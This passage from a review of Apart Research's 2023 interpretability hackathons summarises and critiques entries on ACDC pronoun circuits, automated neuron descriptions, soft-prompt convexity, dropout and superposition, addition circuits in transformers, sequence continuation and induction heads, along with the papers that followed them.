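Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer, who took second place, studied how GPT-2 Small picks a pronoun at the end of a rhetorical question. For example, the next word after "Sarah is a great cook, isn't" should be "she". They searched for the circuit with ACDC, Arthur Conmy's tool for automatic circuit discovery.

ACDC treats the model as a set of connections between components. It works backwards from the output and replaces what passes along each connection with the corresponding value from a second set of prompts, which here had "That person" in place of the name. If the replacement lowers performance by less than a threshold the user chooses, ACDC removes the connection. A low threshold leaves unneeded connections in the circuit, and a high one can remove parts that matter. Nanda considered the team's discussion of the threshold an important contribution.

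One of the resulting circuits kept 65% of the full model's performance with 5% of its (head, position) pairs, where each attention head counts once for every token in the prompt. Nanda thought the 5% figure made the result look better than it was, because most tokens in the sentence probably don't affect the pronoun. For example, GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so a ten-token prompt gives 1,440 pairs, and 5% of them is 72. If only three of the ten positions matter, only 432 pairs are relevant, and the circuit uses a sixth of them.

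Nanda would also have used a name of the opposite gender instead of "That person". With "That person", the two prompts differ both in gender and in whether they contain a name, so the circuit may include heads that only find the name. Swapping "Sarah" for "Tom" would leave gender as the main difference.

Mathwin and Corlouer also found a circuit that did better than the full model. That can happen if ACDC removes components that normally make the right answer less likely, like the suppressing heads in the indirect object task. In that case, the circuit scores higher because it leaves out part of what the model does.

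Mathwin's entry, *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small*, ranked first of 15 for mechanistic interpretability, with 4.57 out of 5 from seven raters, but eighth for novelty, according to its submission page. Researchers have since cited it among the early circuit studies of gendered language. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) later applied automated circuit discovery to GPT-2 Small too, as one of three methods for finding the components behind gender bias so that they could change them.

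### Automatic descriptions of neurons

Michelle Lo, who entered alone and came third, wanted to find and describe promising neurons without a person reading every text. Lo's program took the top 20 texts for each neuron from Neuroscope and compared the tokens that activated it most, using FastText, which represents words with similar meanings as nearby vectors. The program kept neurons whose tokens were alike, then tried the five nearest words to each token and added those that increased the activation. Finally, GPT-3 received the tokens, each with a few words of context, and described what they had in common.

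Nanda liked the automation in Lo's *Automated Identification of Potential Feature Neurons* but found its descriptions of neurons too general. The counterexample was neuron 134 in layer 6 of an eight-layer model, which responds to the "1" in "Page: 1" in one particular document format, a much narrower pattern than Lo described. The method was likely to miss this because FastText compares words without their context, so it treats every "1" the same. Nanda suggested also substituting words in the five tokens before the peak. Foote's November entry had already varied the context in this way, and the judges recommended reading it in their feedback on Lo's entry.

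The first filter in Lo's program would probably also have discarded neuron 892, the neuron that won Miller and Neo their prize. It fires on whatever token comes before " an", such as "picked" or "is", and those tokens have little in common.

A description of a neuron is easier to trust if it predicts when the neuron fires. Tigges and colleagues gave their descriptions to a language model, which was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages where a neuron fires from random text. But this test can miss the fault Nanda found. Describing neuron 134 as "page numbers" would be too broad, but the description would still do well if few of the random passages contained a page number.

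### Are soft prompts a convex set?

Five of the six people behind November's Connect Four project returned with four others to study soft prompts. A model turns the words of an ordinary prompt into vectors by looking them up in a fixed table. Prompt tuning instead trains the vectors directly until the model does a task well, without changing the model. The trained vectors are called a soft prompt, and they need not correspond to any words.

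The team trained several soft prompts for the same GPT-2 task and got a different one each time. They then mixed them. If *a* and *b* are two soft prompts, a mixture is

*p* = *λa* + (1 − *λ*)*b*, with *λ* between 0 and 1

so *λ* = 0.5 gives the point halfway between them. The mixtures did about as well on the task as the originals. From this the team concluded that the successful prompts form a convex set, meaning a set that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A disc is convex, but a ring is not, because a line across it passes through the hole.

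The experiment makes convexity plausible for the trained prompts but cannot prove it. Convexity requires every mixture of every pair of successful prompts to work, so a single failure would refute it. The tested prompts also came from the same training procedure, which may always end up in the same neighbourhood. If the successful prompts formed two separate discs and training only ever reached one, every mixture of trained prompts would work even though the full set was not convex.

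*Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* (Bailey et al., 2023) gives some reason to suspect such a gap. It found that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language. A natural-language prompt that solves the task is also in the set of successful prompts, so if that set were fully convex, every mixture of that prompt and a successful soft prompt would work too. Nanda was unsure how compelling the specific results were, but he was impressed by how much the team had done on a technically hard problem in one weekend.

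## April and July 2023: editions 2.0 and 3.0

Apart Research's newsletter described four projects after the April weekend but didn't name winners or give attendance figures. The July project reports don't mention prizes either. The entries below are therefore the best-documented ones, and may not have won prizes.

The four April projects in the newsletter looked for tipping points in a model's training, improved TransformerLens, built a browser for the neurons of a model that plays Othello, and studied dropout.

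### Two networks with a hidden rule

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn spent the weekend on two puzzles set by the researcher Stephen Casper, one about an image network and one about a transformer. For each network, Casper asked what rule had produced its training labels and how the network worked.

Most hackathon projects had no known answer to check against. In this case Casper knew the rule, so he could identify a wrong guess. Claims about the network's mechanism need separate evidence, because a network can reach the right labels by a different calculation or learn only an approximation of the rule.

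*Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* gives their answer for the image network and describes it as confirmed. They submitted an early version at the end of the hackathon, and Heimersheim later added intervention tests and causal scrubbing. Both methods test the proposed mechanism, which a correct guess at the rule would not establish. An intervention test changes an internal value and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Causal scrubbing swaps in values from other inputs where the explanation implies the swap should make no difference. If performance drops, the explanation is incomplete.

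StefanHex (2023), Heimersheim's username, wrote in a follow-up on the transformer that they had solved that challenge too and understood how the network assigns its labels. According to both posts, the work began at "the last Alignment Jam". GreaterWrong's *Alignment Jam*, an index of posts from the series, dates the first post to 9 May, and the second followed on 25 May. The next hackathon began on 26 May, so the phrase must refer to the April edition.

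### Dropout and superposition

Edoardo Pona asked whether dropout, which means randomly switching off neurons during training, reduces superposition. If so, dropout might be a simple way to make models easier to interpret. *Superposition and Dropout*, Pona's write-up, describes the work as part of "the second Alignment Jam". This was apparently Interpretability Hackathon 2.0, since Apart's April newsletter links to Pona's entry.

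Pona used a toy model that Anthropic's researchers had designed. It squeezes a list of features through a smaller hidden layer and then tries to rebuild the list. Pona added dropout to the hidden layer:

hidden layer = dropout(*W* × features)

output = ReLU(*W*ᵀ × hidden layer + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction in which the network stores one feature. A feature is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number. Each feature also has an importance, which sets how much errors in that feature add to the loss.

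With five features and two hidden neurons, the ordinary network stored only the two most important features when all five were always present. When features were rare, it stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. With dropout, it stored at most four, arranged in pairs of opposite directions that lined up with the neurons.

Dropout made the network worse at rebuilding its input, so Pona tested whether it had less superposition only because it had learned less. An ordinary network trained only until it performed as well as the one with dropout still had much more superposition. Extra training didn't close the performance gap.

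Pona tentatively suggests that spreading a feature over several neurons exposes it to more damage from dropout. If dropout switches off each neuron with probability *p*, a feature spread over *k* neurons has a (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of losing none of them. At a dropout rate of 15%, that chance is 85% for one neuron and 52% for four.

However, when features differed in importance and were rarely zero, dropout made the network store the less important ones weakly, which left room for more superposition. With equal importance, dropout only reduced superposition. Pona suggested that the network relies less on *W* and more on the bias *b*, which dropout doesn't touch. The smaller weights would then interfere less with one another, so adding another feature would do less harm.

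In July, Thaman and colleagues studied the same question as part of *Experiments in Superposition*. They too found that dropout suppressed superposition when features were rare and caused interference when features were common. But moderate dropout moved the feature directions out of alignment with the neurons, and alignment returned only at rates above about 50%. Pona described the main dropout rate in the April study as quite aggressive, so the two results may be compatible.

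The July team also stored 32 features in hidden layers of 20 to 120 neurons, and at every layer size found neurons that responded to several features. In the larger layers, this isn't evidence of superposition. The team applied the ReLU only to the output, so the network works equally well if all the feature directions in its hidden layer rotate together. A feature therefore need not align with a single neuron, however many neurons there are.

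### OthelloScope

Othello-GPT is a transformer trained to make random legal moves in the board game Othello. Its creators had concluded that it did not represent the board linearly, that is, as directions in its activations. Shortly before the April weekend, Nanda showed that it did, if each square is labeled "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white. OthelloScope let researchers look through many of this network's neurons, as Neuroscope did for language models.

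*π Benchmarks for safety*, an entry at the ninth Alignment Jam, proposed using another tool, DeepDecipher, to search for neurons associated with ill intent. DeepDecipher has a similar purpose to OthelloScope, but it is unclear whether it was developed from OthelloScope.

### Thirty-two small heads that add

In the main project in *Experiments in Superposition*, Kunvar Thaman, Alice Rigg, Narmeen Oozeer and Joshua David investigated whether attention heads can together perform more tasks than there are heads, just as neurons can represent more features than there are neurons. They trained a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP to add two six-digit numbers. Each of its 32 heads had only two dimensions, so the team could plot a head's internal values on a flat chart. In head 19, for example, the ten digits lay roughly on a circle. After 1,000 passes through 25,000 training sums, the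 model reached about 98% accuracy on new sums.

The team wrote every number backwards, units first, which makes carrying much easier. Suppose the tens digits are 4 and 5 and the model is about to output the hundreds digit. If the tens digit of its answer is 9, nothing carries into the hundreds. If it is 0, a 1 was carried from the units, and another 1 carries into the hundreds. The model can get the carry from the digit it has just produced, so it needs only five tokens: the two hundreds digits, the two tens digits and the tens digit of the answer.

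To see what each head contributed, the team set the output of all the other heads to zero and plotted the logit of the correct units digit for all 100 pairs of units digits. For each pair, some heads raised that logit and others lowered it, and the heads that raised it varied from pair to pair. The team concluded that different combinations of heads handle different sums.

The plots don't prove that, because they show only the correct digit's logit. A head that raised all ten digits' logits equally would look helpful without affecting the answer. The team also didn't test any combination of heads, for example by removing a group and checking that only its sums failed. How the heads encode the pairs remained a question for later work.

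Their argument that the heads have to cooperate also relies on a miscount. They count 45 pairs of digits with a sum of at most 9, which is more than the 32 heads. The correct count is 55 if 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 are separate pairs, or 30 if they are the same pair. Since the order doesn't change the sum, a model could treat the two alike, which would leave fewer pairs than heads.

The entry also covered TinyStories, a family of small models trained on simple children's stories. The team compared the output weights of 4,096 neurons in one of them and found clusters of similar neurons, which disappeared when they replaced the weights with random ones. The team hadn't yet looked at what those neurons respond to or finished their version of Neuroscope for these models.

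### Adding from left to right

Philip Quirke also worked on addition in July, but ran no experiments. In the report, *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition* (2023), Quirke attributed this to time pressure and inexperience with TransformerLens. Nanda and colleagues had trained a one-layer model on five-digit sums and noticed that it improved suddenly on each digit of the answer at a different point in training. Quirke tried to explain this by listing the tasks that any method of addition must perform.

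Three months later, *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) tested the same five tasks, under slightly different names, on a trained model. Fazl Barez worked at Apart and the University of Oxford.

| Weekend name | Name in the paper | Task | Expected gain in accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaseAdd | Base Add | Add two digits and ignore carries, so 7 + 9 gives 6 | 50% |
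| ForceCarry | Make Carry 1 | Check whether two digits add to 10 or more | None alone |
| Sum9 | Make Sum 9 | Check whether two digits add to exactly 9 | None alone |
| UseForceCarry | Use Carry 1 | Add the carry from the column to the right | 45% |
| UseSum9 | Use Sum 9 | Pass a carry on through a column that adds to 9 | 5% |

The percentages come from counting digit pairs. Of the 100 possible pairs, 45 add to 10 or more, so the column to the right creates a carry by itself 45% of the time. Another 10 pairs add to exactly 9, and about half the time these pass along a carry from further right. That leaves 50% of cases with no carry, where BaseAdd is enough.

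Unlike Thaman's model, this one writes the largest digit first, so it has to output the thousands before it has output the hundreds. Quirke and Barez found that it uses nothing it has calculated before the equals sign. For a middle digit such as the thousands, its three heads then look at three columns:

- one head adds the two thousands digits
- one checks whether the hundreds create a carry or add to 9
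- one checks whether the tens create a carry

These heads have ten, three and two possible results, which makes 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez think the MLP has memorised the right digit for each, but they did not prove it. They have stronger evidence for the adding head's role. When they replaced its output with an average, the model's loss, a measure of its error, rose from 0.05 to 3.7 on questions that need only Base Add. Replacing the output of either of the other heads raised the loss to 0.08.

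Because the model looks at only three columns, it does badly on sums where a carry has to pass through two columns that each add to 9. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the carry starts in the units and passes through the tens and the hundreds. The head that covers the tens checks only whether they create a carry themselves, so the model misses the one from the units. It does well on simpler cases like 45 + 55. With random digits, only about one sum in 220 has a chain that reaches the thousands in this way, so an average score would hardly reveal the problem. Quirke and Barez found it by working out which sums should be hard and then testing them.

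The weekend report got at least one detail wrong. Nanda had noted that "token 0" tends to improve early, and Quirke took that token to be the units digit, which never needs a carry. In the trained model, the leading digit, which can only be 0 or 1, improved much faster than the others.

The machine learning conference ICLR published the paper in 2024 under the same title. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) then extended the work to 44 models trained on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of up to 15 digits. Clement Neo was one of the two people who had found the "an" neuron in January.

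### Continuing a sequence

*One is 1* (Mikhail L, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studies a problem from Nanda's list, how GPT-2 Small continues "1 2 3 4". It compares digits with number words, months, days of the week and letters. The report lists Mikhail L as the entrant, with Nanda, Kran and Barez on a separate line.

Activation patching pointed to head 9.1 (head 1 in layer 9) for every kind of sequence. Digits shared nine of their ten most helpful heads with number words, eight with months, and only four with letters.

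The entrant then left the ten heads that helped most on digits unchanged and replaced every other head's output with its average. The remaining circuit kept 65% of the full model's logit difference on digits and 88% on number words and months. But the averages for digits came from sequences such as "11 12 13 14", which also increase by one, so the replaced heads could still signal a rising sequence. The entrant acknowledges this in the report and writes that the section wouldn't belong in a formal paper. The entrant also reports that the search did not find a complete circuit that performed close to the full model.

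Lan and Barez (2023), in *Locating Cross-Task Sequence Continuation Circuits in Transformers*, link to *One is 1* as "a previous project" without saying whose it was. Mikhail L may be Michael Lan, judging by the names. The paper continues the weekend's work, using the same model and the same test sentences ("Adam is 1").

Lan and Barez took their replacement values from random tokens, which removed the sequence altogether. They went through the heads repeatedly, dropping any that the task could do without, until they had a circuit for each task with about 97% of the model's performance. Then they ran each circuit on the other tasks:

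| Circuit | Digits | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97% | 99% | 82% |
| Number words | 53% | 97% | 71% |
| Months | 17% | 71% | 97% |

The digits circuit works on all three tasks, but the months circuit is nearly useless for digits. So the tasks share a core circuit, and digits need additional heads. Three heads mattered most. Head 4.4 detects neighbouring members of a sequence. When a prompt mixed months in order with digits out of order, it linked the months to one another but did not link the digits. Head 7.11 seems to pass this information to the end of the prompt, where head 9.1 promotes the next member.

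The weekend circuit had left out two of these three heads, 4.4 and 7.11, because patching had given them slightly negative scores on digits and the entrant had kept only heads with positive scores. In the paper, removing 4.4 from the digits circuit lowered performance by 67 points, more than removing any other head listed. The weekend's contrasting prompt, "1 2 3 3", may explain the difference. It still contains most of a sequence, so a head that detects sequences would behave similarly on both prompts and patching would show little effect.

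Head 9.1 doesn't explain the whole task. Lan and Barez found that it promotes "three" and "third" when given " two", but "fifth", "fourth" and "third" instead of "April" when given "March". Another component must turn a position in the year into a month, and they suspect the MLP layers do this.

### Induction heads and human memory

In *Relating induction heads in Transformers to temporal context model*, Li compared attention with human recall. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model repeat patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" comes up again, the head attends to the earlier "B" and makes the model more likely to predict "B" next.

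People show a similar tendency in free recall, where they study a list of words and then repeat them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall a word close to it in the list, more often the one after it than the one before.

Ji-An Li gave GPT-2 Small a sequence of 100 common words twice and measured where each head looked on the second pass. The head that best matched the definition of an induction head showed both human tendencies but was much more selective than people are. Li reports a gap of 7.5 in its attention scores, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1,800 to 1. The ratios in human experiments are between 5 and 10.

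Li also had a theoretical argument. The temporal context model, a standard account of free recall, describes memory as a context that changes slowly:

new context = *ρ* × old context + *β* × context retrieved by the current word

Words studied close together have similar contexts, so recalling one makes its neighbours easier to recall. Li showed that this model of recall can be rewritten as a two-layer transformer without MLPs. One head finds where the current word appeared before and retrieves its context, and a second head uses that context to find the neighbours.

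It is unclear whether GPT-2 does it this way, because induction heads can also work by a different route, in which an earlier head marks each word with the one before it. Li switched off several of those earlier heads, expecting this to affect some induction heads much more than others. It affected them generally, so the test couldn't distinguish the two routes. Some heads that weren't induction heads also had the human-like pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't identify the mechanism.

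Li, Zhou and colleagues continued the work in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, a 2024 NeurIPS paper. They compare induction heads with the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, a later relative of the model Li had used, and claim that the two are similar in behaviour, function and mechanism.

### From a weekend to a paper

Apart Research now describes a route from the hackathon, which it calls a Sprint, to a research programme called Studio and then a fellowship. According to Apart Research's *Apart Sprints*, fellows get mentoring, funding and help with publication.

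The papers on addition and sequences followed an earlier version of this route. Quirke and Lan each listed Apart Research as their affiliation and wrote with Barez. Their papers came out in October and November 2023, three and four months after the hackathon. Neo and Michelle Lo, two of the winners of the January hackathon, were among the Apart Lab members whom Lan and Barez thank for comments on their paper, which grew out of the July hackathon.

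Li's paper, by contrast, had no authors from Apart's staff. Li, then at the University of California, San Diego, seems to have used the weekend to try out an idea that became an academic project.

Apart continued to hold interpretability events, usually with partners and narrower themes. A June 2024 hackathon covered computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of prediction that researchers had begun to apply to transformers. Another, with the company Martian, covered routers, which choose the language model that answers a request. Trajectory Labs invited people to a local site for that event, the *Apart x Martian Mechanistic Router Interpretability Hackathon*. In September 2025, ARENA (2025), a training programme in AI safety, held an in-person weekend on misalignment, with sign-up through Apart and $400 of cloud computing credit for each team.

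The tools have changed too. One project on Apart's site used Goodfire's Ember, a commercial interpretability service, to study gender bias in screening job applications. The team found that the model favoured male names when an applicant's skills were an uncertain match. They call this mechanistic interpretability, but the tests in their summary compare the model's outputs and don't require knowledge of its internals. Apart's hackathons between October 2025 and April 2026 covered forecasting, defensive technology, manipulation, technical governance, AI control and biosecurity.
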